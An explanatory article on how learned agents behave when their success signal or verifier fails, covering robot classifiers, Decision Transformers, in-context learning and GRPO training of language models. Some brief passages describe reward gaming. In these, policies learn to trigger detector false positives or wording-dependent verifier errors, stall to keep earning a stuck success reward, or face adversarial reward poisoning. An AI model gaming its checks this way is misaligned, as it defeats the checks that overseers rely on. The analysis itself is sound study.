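# How learned agents behave when their success signal fails or stops updating

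## What is a success signal, and where does an agent depend on it?

A success signal is any input that indicates to an agent, or to the process that trains it, whether a task or a step of one is complete. Robots, game-playing programs and language models that write code all learn from such signals, and some keep using them while they work. A signal can fail for ordinary reasons, such as someone knocking a camera or the person giving feedback going home. How the agent behaves afterwards depends a good deal on what the signal was for, which is easy to overlook because a single number, usually 1 or 0, can serve several purposes at once.

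For example, a robot arm might have to put a cup on a shelf. A camera points at the shelf, and a few times a second a trained image model, the success classifier, labels the latest picture "done" or "not done".

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error, using numerical feedback on its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, defines the standard terms. The agent is the program that controls the arm. Everything it acts on (the motors, the cup, the shelf) is the environment, and the state is the condition of that environment at one moment, such as the cup on the table with the gripper open above it. The agent rarely has access to the full state and instead receives observations, here camera images and joint angles. An action is one motor command. The policy is the rule that picks the next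 action from what the agent observes. It is usually a neural network, so the rule is stored entirely in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

After each action comes a reward, a number that scores it. For the cup, the simplest choice is 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at all other times. An episode is one attempt. It ends when the system reaches a terminal state, after which the arm and cup go back to a starting position and a new episode begins. Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later ones counting for less:

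$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example it is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now if it is 15 steps away, and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. So it is slightly better to get the cup up there quickly. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

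The difference between reward and value matters when signals fail. While the gripper carries the cup towards the shelf, the reward is 0 but the value is high, because a reward of 1 is probably a second or two away. The agent receives the reward from outside at each step. Its estimate of the value is a prediction learned from earlier rewards and stored in its weights, so the agent still has that estimate when the rewards are missing.

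### Where the verdict comes from

In a simulator, a few lines of code can use the cup's coordinates to check whether it is on the shelf. In a real kitchen those coordinates aren't available, so engineers add sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier projects needed for their reward functions, including thermal cameras to track fluids and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. A pressure pad on the shelf could detect the cup, but the next task would need different hardware. A person can also watch and press a button when the robot succeeds. For language models that work on mathematics or code, the signal often comes from a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

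Success at placing a cup is easy to see in a picture but hard to write down as a rule about pixels. Singh and colleagues point out that users often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so. But a typical training run collects tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far too many to label by hand. People therefore label a modest number of images, and a classifier trained on those labels judges the rest. One of their tasks, pushing a mug onto a coaster, resembles the cup and shelf example. In their experiments on real robots, the software asked a person for between 25 and 75 labels per run.

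In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the experimenters collected labels by steering the robot through the task with a hand controller and clicking its button at the moment of success. Images with a click were labeled 1 and the others 0. For *HACTS* (2025), in which a robot learns to close a trash bin, the team collected 200 examples of completed tasks and around 1,000 of uncompleted ones, trained a classifier on them, and queried it at every step of the robot's training.

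A classifier of this sort usually serves one task. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate one for each of four assembly jobs because success looks so different in each. The alternative is a general model that takes the task as text. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treats detection as a question about images (roughly, "did the robot put the cup on the shelf?") and proposes using the same model as a source of reward or as an evaluator. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent open model that takes the written instruction and ten frames of the attempt, plus final frames from other cameras where they exist. Any of these detectors can report success when the task was not done (a false positive) or failure when it was (a false negative), and a policy in training can learn behavior that triggers false positives.

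### Four places where the signal can matter

An agent most obviously depends on its success signal during training. A learning algorithm takes the recorded observations, actions and rewards and adjusts the weights so that actions which led to reward become more likely. In many systems, this eventually stops for good. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which engineers train the policy, freeze its weights and put it to work. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, worked this way. The owner of a cup robot trained this way could disconnect the classifier on delivery without changing the weights. Other systems keep learning while in use. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developers turn programmers' responses to its suggestions into reward. After releasing a model, the developers have the data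 for the next update within 1.5 to 2 hours.

The success signal can also be part of the policy's input. An ordinary robot policy receives images and joint angles but no reward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built a policy whose input at every step includes the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The signal can also affect the input indirectly. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a robot on a two-stage task in which the policy receives the number of the current stage, and a learned success model advances that number. A wrong judgment from the success model therefore changes the policy's input, even though the policy doesn't receive the judgment itself.

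An agent may also depend on a success signal to decide when to stop or move on. Suppose the cup is the first of several chores. Many robots split such work between a planner, which issues instructions like "put the cup on the shelf", and a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and the instruction into movements. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as a loop inside a loop. The VLA keeps acting on an instruction until a termination condition holds, and then the planner issues the next one. This condition, written $\beta(o,t)$, is a function of the current observation and the time. It can be a success detector, a fixed timer, or the planner's advance estimate of how long the instruction will take. With a timer or an estimate, the decision to move on doesn't depend on a success signal that could fail.

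Finally, something has to end the attempt and put the cup back on the table. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing robot policies with little human help, uses a classifier to score each trial and a learned reset policy to undo what the tested policy did. During training, when the reset happens also determines which situations the robot practises. If the episode ends while the cup is still in the gripper, the robot does not practise letting go.

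One model can supply the success signal in all of these places. In the robot training that Liang and colleagues describe, the Robometer model supplies the reward. An episode counts as a success and ends when Robometer's success probability for the latest time step exceeds 0.6. If that hasn't happened by step 240, the episode ends anyway and the scene resets. In the two-stage version (corn into a pot, then the lid on), a detected success in stage one moves the robot on to stage two and restarts the clock at 200 steps. A fault in Robometer would affect the weights, the policy's input, the order of the steps and the resets at once.

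### Four faults

A stuck signal keeps the same value whatever the agent does. If the video feed freezes on the empty shelf, for example, the verdict stays "not done" even when the cup is on the shelf. If the feed freezes just after a success, the verdict stays "done" from then on. Stuck signals are hard to spot because they are often right. "Not done" is correct for most of any attempt, so a signal stuck at that value looks normal until the cup is on the shelf.

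A flickering signal switches between right and wrong verdicts from one check to the next. This can happen when the verdict depends on a threshold. The classifiers in *PAKT*, for example, produce a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 only if the score is above 0.85. Suppose the cup stays on the shelf while a passing shadow changes the score from 0.87 to 0.84 and then to 0.86. The verdicts would be "done", "not done" and "done".

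A late success signal correctly describes a moment that has passed. The 10,000 training steps in the Robometer set-up took about 40 minutes, or roughly a quarter of a second each, so a verdict that came two seconds late would describe the scene eight steps earlier. Software can correct for this delay in learning by storing the robot's experience first and attaching the rewards to the stored steps afterwards, as Liang and colleagues do. It can't correct for the delay when the signal is used to stop the robot, because the arm has already spent two more seconds moving around the cup by the time "done" arrives.

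A signal is missing when it gives no value at all, for example because the camera is unplugged or the classifier has crashed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) lists common causes, including people's limited time, failing hardware, and rewards that exist in the laboratory but not after deployment.

### No reward is different from a reward of zero

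A signal of zero means that a check took place and the cup was not on the shelf, while a missing signal leaves open whether it was. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. In its framework, the environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent observes of it. The agent receives either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which stands for "unobservable reward". In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. The robot receives no negative feedback, but the spill is as undesirable as it would have been with the owner in the room.

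The difference shows up in the arithmetic of learning. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it towards the latest evidence:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the change in the estimate. Suppose the estimate for releasing the cup on the shelf is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the episode ends there, so the future term is zero. A reward of 0 lowers the estimate to 0.81, and ten in a row lower it to about 0.31. With $\bot$, $r$ has no value, so the formula has no result. The programmer must either skip the update, which leaves the estimate at 0.9, or substitute some number, and zero is the tempting choice.

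Replacing a missing reward with 0 can also mislead an agent. In a maze task that Duan and colleagues used, each step gives a reward of −0.04, so a gap filled with 0 would look better than an ordinary step. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C, in which the agent observes its rewards only when it asks for monitoring. The best policy moves back and forth between B and C for a total reward of 0. Moving between A and B involves a penalty, but an agent that does not ask for monitoring and treats $\bot$ as 0 never records it. That route then seems to give a total reward of 2, so the agent settles on it even though it is worse.

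Sparse rewards and stuck signals are both easy to confuse with missing rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) distinguishes sparse rewards from missing ones. In the cup task, which is sparse, the robot may receive hundreds of zeros before a single 1, but it observes every zero. For stuck signals, the relevant assumption is that the monitor is truthful, meaning it either reveals the true reward or hides it. Kazemipour and colleagues make this assumption and give a monitor that always returns 0 as an example of what it excludes. Their theory therefore covers the missing signal from an unplugged camera but not the stuck signal from a frozen one. If software writes a 0 whenever the camera is unplugged, the missing signal becomes a stuck one and the theory no longer applies.

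### The same fault in different places

The same fault can have no effect, confuse the agent or retrain it, depending on which of the four places it reaches. An example is the frozen picture of the empty shelf, with the verdict stuck at "not done".

If the robot's weights are fixed, its policy does not take the verdict as an input, and a timer ends each step, the fault does not change its behaviour. The robot still puts the cup on the shelf, and only the log is wrong. If the policy does take the verdict as an input, its weights are still unchanged, but that input now matches an unfinished task while the camera images match a finished one. The robot's behaviour then depends on how the policy learned to use the verdict during training. If a planner waits for a detector to report success, the VLA keeps carrying out "put the cup on the shelf" with the cup already there, and the next chore does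 not begin. If the verdict controls the resets, every attempt runs to its time limit, including the successful ones.

In all of these cases, repairing the camera fixes the problem by the next attempt at the latest. A robot that is still learning is worse off, because each good placement gets a 0 and each update lowers the estimated value of the movements that work. Those changes remain in the weights after the camera is repaired, so the robot needs more training to undo them.

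## Does a trained agent notice when its reward stops?

A trained agent usually doesn't notice when its reward stops, because most trained policies don't take the reward as an input. With fixed weights, the cup robot's network returns the same motor command for the same camera image and joint angles, whether the success classifier is running or unplugged. If a policy picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities, those probabilities stay the same. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) observes that research on reward tampering has concentrated on the training phase. That focus makes sense for these policies, because the reward doesn't affect their behavior after training.

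*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) explains that an ordinary agent can do without reward when it has a single objective, its environment does not change, and its weights are no longer updated. Because the weights are fixed, a faulty reward cannot alter the policy.

### After the goal

Losing the signal can still affect a fixed policy indirectly if the signal also ends the episode. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) makes the common assumption that the first reward of 1 puts the agent in a terminal state, where it collects 0 until time runs out. On a real robot, this corresponds to a reset. The training data then contain many images of the arm approaching the shelf but hardly any of an empty gripper next to a cup that is already in place. If the classifier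 fails and nothing else stops the robot, the policy has to act on images that were rare in its training data.

There is little direct evidence of what a robot arm does after it has placed a cup on a shelf and its training episode would have ended, so this account rests mostly on reasoning. The network outputs a command for any image, including unfamiliar ones. In Q-learning, the update for the final step leaves out estimated future reward, so training never corrects the estimates for actions that start from the terminal state. Those estimates come from whatever the network learned about similar-looking states. The arm might stay still, or it might repeat the placing movement and knock the cup off the shelf, and nothing in the training made the harmless outcome more likely. If episodes had instead had a fixed length, with a reward for every step the cup stayed in place, training would have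 favored leaving the cup alone.

A common way of scoring robots ignores what they do after they first succeed. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that watches video, runs each test attempt for a fixed number of steps. Following earlier practice in the field, it counts an attempt as a success if the goal condition holds at any step. A robot that placed the cup correctly and swept it off a second later would still be scored as successful.

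A direct test would be to train a policy with resets at the goal, freeze its weights, switch off the resets and record what it does. The closest results come from two agents that were still learning, so they illustrate the problem but don't answer the question.

In one test, a simulated car has to climb a hill. Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, normally ends the episode as soon as the car reaches position 0.45, but *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) removed that rule. Its agent plans moves with a learned model of the car's motion and has a built-in preference for positions around 0.45. The agent reached the goal in every run, which is all that Gym's criterion requires. But in the tenth episode it spent only 38% of its steps in the goal region, down from 66% in the second and not much above the 32% achieved by random pushing. The preference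 peaks at exactly 0.45, which is on the slope just below the hilltop, so the agent kept trying to stop the car there instead of letting it come to rest at the end of the track. Gym's usual rule would have hidden this by ending the episode when the car arrived.

*CaPtain* (2026) describes an agent that operates a robot through a limited number of requests and has to call a "finish" function itself. Late in its reinforcement learning, the host program's success rate held at about 65%, while a stricter measure fell from about 60% to 44%. In the lost episodes, the agent solved the task, then used up its remaining requests on measuring and looking again. The critic, a network that estimates the value of each state during training, gave a value of about 1 to every state after success, so its estimates gave no credit for stopping. The rest of the scoring did little to discourage the extra requests,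 since an episode with a missed finish still earned 0.25 and the penalty for extra requests was capped. The team released an earlier version of the policy and suggested giving the decision to finish its own training target.

### Agents that keep a running total

Some policies do take the reward as an input, and they need it for as long as they run. Vamplew and Foale's subject is multi-objective agents, which receive a separate reward for each of several aims. A utility function turns the totals into a single number. If that function is non-linear, the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected, so designers usually append the running total to the state:

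$$\mathbf{r}^{acc}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i, \qquad s^A_t = (s_t,\ \mathbf{r}^{acc}_t)$$

The policy takes this combined state $s^A_t$ as input, so something has to keep supplying rewards after training ends. According to Vamplew and Foale, researchers had overlooked this because most of their work was on performance during learning.

The example is abstract, but its numbers could count meals that an agent delivers to two households, A and B. The utility of a day is the smaller of the two totals, so it measures fairness. In the morning the agent picks one of two plans. Under the "gamble" plan, four meals go to one household at random, and in the afternoon the agent sends four more to a household of its choice. Under the "even" plan, each household has three meals by the end of the day, and the agent has no further choice to make. After a gamble, the afternoon state looks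 the same whichever household got the first four meals, so the agent can learn which one it was only from the reward.

With true rewards, gambling is the best plan. The running total in the afternoon is either (4, 0) or (0, 4), the agent serves the household with 0, and the day ends at (4, 4) with a utility of 4. Suppose the true rewards are unavailable after deployment, and the engineers substitute a model that predicts them. The best prediction the model can learn for the gamble is the average, (2, 2). The agent still gambles because its training favored gambling, but its running total in the afternoon is now (2, 2) in both cases. So half the time it serves the wrong household, and the day ends at (8, 0) or (0, 8) with a utility of 0. The mean utility is 2, compared with 3 for the even plan.

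The agent also never encountered a total of (2, 2) in training, so its network could respond to it unpredictably. The same problem would arise if software recorded missing rewards as zero, because a total of (0, 0) would also be unfamiliar. If engineers know that true rewards will be unavailable, Vamplew and Foale propose training the agent on the predicted ones from the start, so that it learns the even plan. This yields one unit less utility than having the true rewards, but one unit more than swapping in the predictions later.

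The paper reports no experiment with a trained agent, but simple arithmetic shows that no policy can average more than 2 after a blind gamble. It is less clear how often real tasks have this structure. The running total adds nothing in a fully deterministic environment, or where the only non-zero reward comes on the last step, as with the cup. The substitute also does less harm if fairness only has to hold on average over many days. For that goal, Vamplew and Foale cite an earlier argument that the total should consist of expected rewards anyway. A reward model can keep supplying these after deployment.

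### A target that counts down

Decision Transformers also read the reward, in the form of a countdown. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded episodes. For each step the data give the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns to predict the action from the state, the return-to-go and the steps before. To use it, an operator enters the desired total as the first return-to-go, and after every step the software subtracts the reward that has just come in:

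$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t$$

Suppose a robot has to collect ten items from a room, each worth a reward of 1, and the operator enters a target of 10. If the reward stays at zero while the robot keeps collecting, the robot's input no longer matches the number of items left in the room.

| Items collected | Return-to-go with a working reward | Return-to-go with the reward stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
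| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the return-to-go is still ten although the room is empty. This combination never occurs in the training data, where the return-to-go always equals what the recorded agent went on to collect. A reward stuck at 1 causes the opposite error. The return-to-go reaches zero after ten steps, perhaps with only two items collected, and then falls to −1, −2 and so on, values that never occur in recordings of this task. In the cup task, a reward stuck at 0 would have no visible effect until the cup is on the shelf, because the return-to-go is supposed to stay at 1 until then.

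How much the robot's actions would change depends on how strongly the network relies on this input, and findings on that differ. Chen and colleagues tried a wide range of target returns and found that the returns their agents achieved were highly correlated with the targets on every task. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), Tanaka, Abe and colleagues found much weaker control on a simulated walking robot called Ant. Whatever the target, the return-to-go fell far below zero, so the agent kept collecting reward well after reaching the requested total. They also found that the network's attention scores, which determine how much each input contributes, gave nearly all the weight to the states and very little to the return-to-go.

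They then redesigned the network so that it could not ignore the return-to-go, which reduced the gap between the requested and the achieved return by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. The redesigned network should therefore be more vulnerable to a stuck reward than the original, which makes little use of the return-to-go. Neither team tested a reward that fails while the agent is running.

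In one experiment in the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the last step of the episode and then gave the total. On three datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the Decision Transformer scored 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5, against 107.6, 67.6 and 82.7 with ordinary rewards (100 is expert level). A rival method based on Q-learning fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0. The delay also applied to the training data, so the network had learned from episodes in which the return-to-go never moved. The result shows that the method can learn from late rewards, but not how it behaves when a return-to-go that counted down in training later freezes.

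Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that, in theory, only the latest return-to-go should matter, because the earlier ones add nothing except past rewards. When they hid the earlier values from the network, scores on nine datasets changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. The policy still depends on the reward, because the latest value is the original target minus every reward so far. A single missed reward therefore shifts every later return-to-go by the amount of that reward.

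*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team, reports that a return-to-go that is too high or too low generally hurts performance. Operators usually start it above the highest possible return to get the best behavior from the network. A stuck reward would keep the input at that level for the whole episode.

The second paper also found tasks where the reward history seems to matter. A design that combined each state with only its own return-to-go worked very well for simulated walking robots. It failed on tasks in which a simulated hand uses a hammer or opens a door, where designs that read the whole series did best. The team's explanation is that rewards in the hand tasks jump after tiny changes in the state, so a jump marks an event that is otherwise hard to detect. If its rewards stopped, an agent that relied on these jumps would lose information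 about its surroundings as well as its return-to-go countdown.

Some variants avoid the subtraction. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two, Autotuned Decision Transformer and Reinformer, in which a network predicts a suitable return-to-go. If the prediction uses only observed states, a failed reward sensor can't affect it, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

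### Learning from rewards without changing weights

The reward matters most to agents that learn while they run even though their weights are fixed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning by the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ for the current observation and $C_t$ for the context, a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. *RL²*, with the last reward among its inputs, was an early example. Training teaches the network how to work out a new task from such a record, so a fault in the rewards misleads it in much the way it would mislead an ordinary agent during training.

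Sasnauskas and colleagues measured how much corrupted rewards worsen a trained agent's choices. In their main test, the agent gets 500 plays on five slot machines with different average payouts. Its score is the regret, which is how much less it earns in total than it would by always playing the best machine. The team trained an adversary to alter the rewards that the agent observed on 40% of the plays. They also trained a second version of the network on corrupted records labelled with the correct action, so that it could learn to choose well despite the corruption. For comparison, they tested Thompson sampling, a standard hand-written method for this problem.

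| Regret over 500 plays (lower is better) | True rewards | Rewards altered by an adversary | Rewards with random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Network with robust training | 13.0 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 34.2 |

Robust training removed more than half of the damage from the adversary and reduced performance only slightly when the rewards were true. The reduction was larger in a small grid with two goals, where the ordinary network earned 306.8 with true rewards and the robust one earned about 267. Under attack, the ordinary network's reward fell to 143.5, while the robust one still earned about 267.

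The column for random offsets is more relevant to accidental faults. In that test, each machine's payout is off by a fixed random amount, roughly what a badly calibrated sensor would produce, and robust training brought no benefit. The protection seems to be specific to the kind of corruption used in training. When the adversary could adapt to the agent's behavior during the 500 plays, the regret of a robust network trained against a fixed adversary rose to 88.1. Training against the adaptive adversary reduced it to 37.1.

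Rewards that stop halfway are a different fault, and they can mislead an agent that chooses machines by their average reward. Suppose the agent has played the best machine 50 times for an average of 0.8, and knows another that pays 0.6. If the next 50 rewards from the best machine were all recorded as zero, its average would fall to 0.4. The agent would switch to the other machine before then, even though the best machine was still paying as before. If those rewards were left unrecorded instead, the average would stay at 0.8.

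In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer to find a hidden reward in square grids and branching mazes, given a record of earlier exploration. A single reward in the record was enough for near-perfect performance in the grids. When they removed the rewards from the record, the network's internal map of the grid was largely unaffected, while its map of the maze changed more. The network can therefore still work out the layout of a place without any reward, but it has no reward location to head for.

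In the mazes, the analysis suggests that the network marks the remembered steps on the path between the start and the reward. At a junction with no such mark, the agent moves back towards the start by default, which is nearly always right because only 6 of the 127 positions call for a left or right turn. Without a reward, no steps would be marked, so the agent should go back to the start from anywhere and stay there. This is a prediction from the mechanism, because the test without rewards covered only the internal maps.

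Rewards in the context can also be out of date. Run and Ding point out that in a changing environment, a longer record may contain more evidence about a situation that no longer exists. If someone moves the goal, the old rewards still point to the old place until they drop out of the context or newer ones outweigh them. The old record can become useful again if the goal moves back. Run and Ding found that most evaluations measure performance on new tasks or the benefit of a longer context. They call for tests of whether an agent can disregard outdated rewards, which these evaluations don't show. A broken sensor makes the problem harder, because the network receives the same run of zeros whether the goal has moved or the sensor has failed.

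Language models can also work this way, with earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt, though the reward's effect in this setting is disputed. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, 2026) gave models their previous attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks. Seeing the attempts improved performance. Flipping the scores, so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best, reduced the improvement only slightly, and randomizing or removing the scores made almost no difference.

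A stricter comparison with six models kept the attempts identical and changed only the scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 did no better with the attempts than without them. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with flipped or random scores as with true ones. Only the remaining 14 did best with the true scores, though this count may be slightly low because ties counted against the reward. Marking every attempt as a complete failure barely reduced copying. The share of new programs that matched an earlier attempt fell from 30.5% to about 27%, compared with 16.3% when the model hadn't seen the attempts.

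*Reward Is Enough* (2025) had reported the opposite, that language models improved less without rewards. Asking the model for a different answer each time, with no reward, also did significantly worse than the full method. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. The 2025 work tracked the best answer so far, which favors any method that produces varied answers, while Kwon and colleagues averaged over all new attempts. The newer study is more direct because it holds the attempts fixed, but it leaves out models with more than 100 billion parameters and models trained to learn from rewards in context. For the small and mid-sized models it covers, a broken reward would do little harm because the models made little use of a correct one.

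### A robot that sees only its success scores

Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl went furthest in making a policy depend on its success signal. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021), they trained a simulated humanoid robot to grab and lift a cube. They also trained an image classifier on 6,400 labeled pictures to score each camera image for success. The score was the reward, and the policy's only input was the last 15 scores, with no images or joint angles.

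The scores rise as the hand approaches the cube, so a series of them indicates whether the hand is getting closer. The best policies from two learning algorithms succeeded in 97.04% and 96.78% of attempts, while the best policy that used raw images succeeded in 88.04%.

Mouliets and colleagues did not test a failing classifier, but their design leaves little doubt about what would happen. If the score freezes, all 15 inputs are identical after 15 steps. Both algorithms produce policies that always give the same output for the same input, so from then on the arm receives the same command, wherever the hand and the cube are, until the attempt ends at the 50-action limit. The image-based policy, which had an 88% success rate, would carry on as before because it used the classifier only in training.

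## What happens to learning when the reward sticks, flickers or arrives late?

While an agent is still learning, a faulty reward affects how its weights change, in a way that depends on both the fault and the learning method. When the reward sticks at zero, an agent trained with Q-learning gradually unlearns a good action, while a language model trained with a method commonly used for mathematics and code stops learning.

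### A reward stuck at zero

Suppose the cup robot has learned a value of 1 for releasing the cup on the shelf. If the classifier then sticks at "not done", each release takes a tenth off the estimate, as in the earlier Q-learning example with a learning rate of 0.1:

$$Q_n = 0.9^n, \qquad Q_7 \approx 0.48, \qquad Q_{10} \approx 0.35$$

The estimate levels off at 1, so it falls just as fast after a million successes as after a hundred.

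How soon the robot's behavior changes depends on its alternatives. Suppose it can also put the cup on a tray, where a separate pressure pad gives a reward of 0.5. After the seventh zero from the shelf, the robot switches to the tray. Someone then repairs the camera. One successful release on the shelf would raise its estimated reward from 0.48 to 0.53, enough for the robot to switch back, but it now releases cups there only through random exploration. If it picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, it tries the shelf about once in 40 attempts, so it needs about 40 attempts to return after taking seven to leave.

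If all the rewards come from the broken classifier, the robot's estimate of every action's value drifts towards zero. The estimate for the best action falls first, because the robot tries that action most often, and then the estimate for the next best. Eventually the robot rates no action above another, unless movements carry a small penalty, in which case it learns to do whatever is penalized least.

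### A reward stuck at success

Now suppose the classifier sticks at "done" and pays 1 at every step, and the episode continues until the robot presses a "finished" button. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

Pressing the button earns 1 for that step and nothing afterwards, so training favors never finishing. A time limit of 200 steps hardly changes this, because continuing is still worth about 87. The robot also has no reason to put the cup on the shelf, since the reward is the same wherever the cup is.

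If both estimates start at 1, the preference for carrying on appears after a single update, which raises that option's estimate to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 + 0.99 \times 1) = 1.099$. The estimate takes almost 700 updates to reach 50.

The incentive to stall depends on what ends an episode. In the Robometer training described earlier, an episode ends when the detector registers success. A detector stuck at success would end each attempt at the first step and give the same reward for any action. The robot would have no reason to stall, but it would also get hardly any practice.

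### Why a stuck verifier gives a language model nothing to learn from

Many language models learn mathematics and programming through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and a verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

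When the verifier is stuck, all eight answers in the group get the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient (the direction in which training would adjust the weights). GRPO only compares answers with each other, so unlike Q-learning, it does not make good answers less likely when every answer scores zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. For example, a model may solve an easy question every time. Some versions of the algorithm filter out such groups. A few stuck verdicts could therefore go unnoticed, although a completely stuck verifier would show up as an average reward of exactly 0 or 1.

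Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If the reward gave no gradient, only this penalty would still act on the model, pulling it back towards its untrained behavior.

### One number for random errors

Verifiers that are wrong some of the time need a more general measure. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean, only the gap between these averages can teach the model anything:

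$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index.

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips 40% of verdicts at random | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stuck at "right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck at "wrong" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the opposite of the truth | 1 | 1 | −1 |

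A coin toss and a stuck verifier both have a $J$ of 0, but the stuck verifier causes no weight updates, while the coin toss causes updates in random directions that cancel out only on average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ implies for the course of training. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question, then in their simplified model of GRPO it changes at the rate

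$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive $J$ makes wrong answers die out, a negative $J$ makes them take over, and a $J$ of 0 leaves their share unchanged apart from random drift. When half the answers are wrong, $\sigma$ is 0.5 both for a perfect verifier and for one that flips 40% of its verdicts. Learning with the flips then runs at exactly one fifth of the normal speed.

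The theory predicts that a noisy verifier with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, though this can take a long time. Late in training, the share of wrong answers, $p$, shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, but only to $1/t$ with one that produces some false negatives. If the model never produces a correct answer, $p$ stays at 1 regardless of the verifier.

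This assumes that errors occur at random among correct answers and among wrong ones. If errors depend on an answer's wording, a policy can learn to trigger them, and $J$ does not measure that risk.

### Training on flipped verdicts

In experiments, the sign of $J$ predicts the direction of learning fairly well. Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while corrupting the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. Slower learning also lowers scores when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with a $J$ of 0.3 scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

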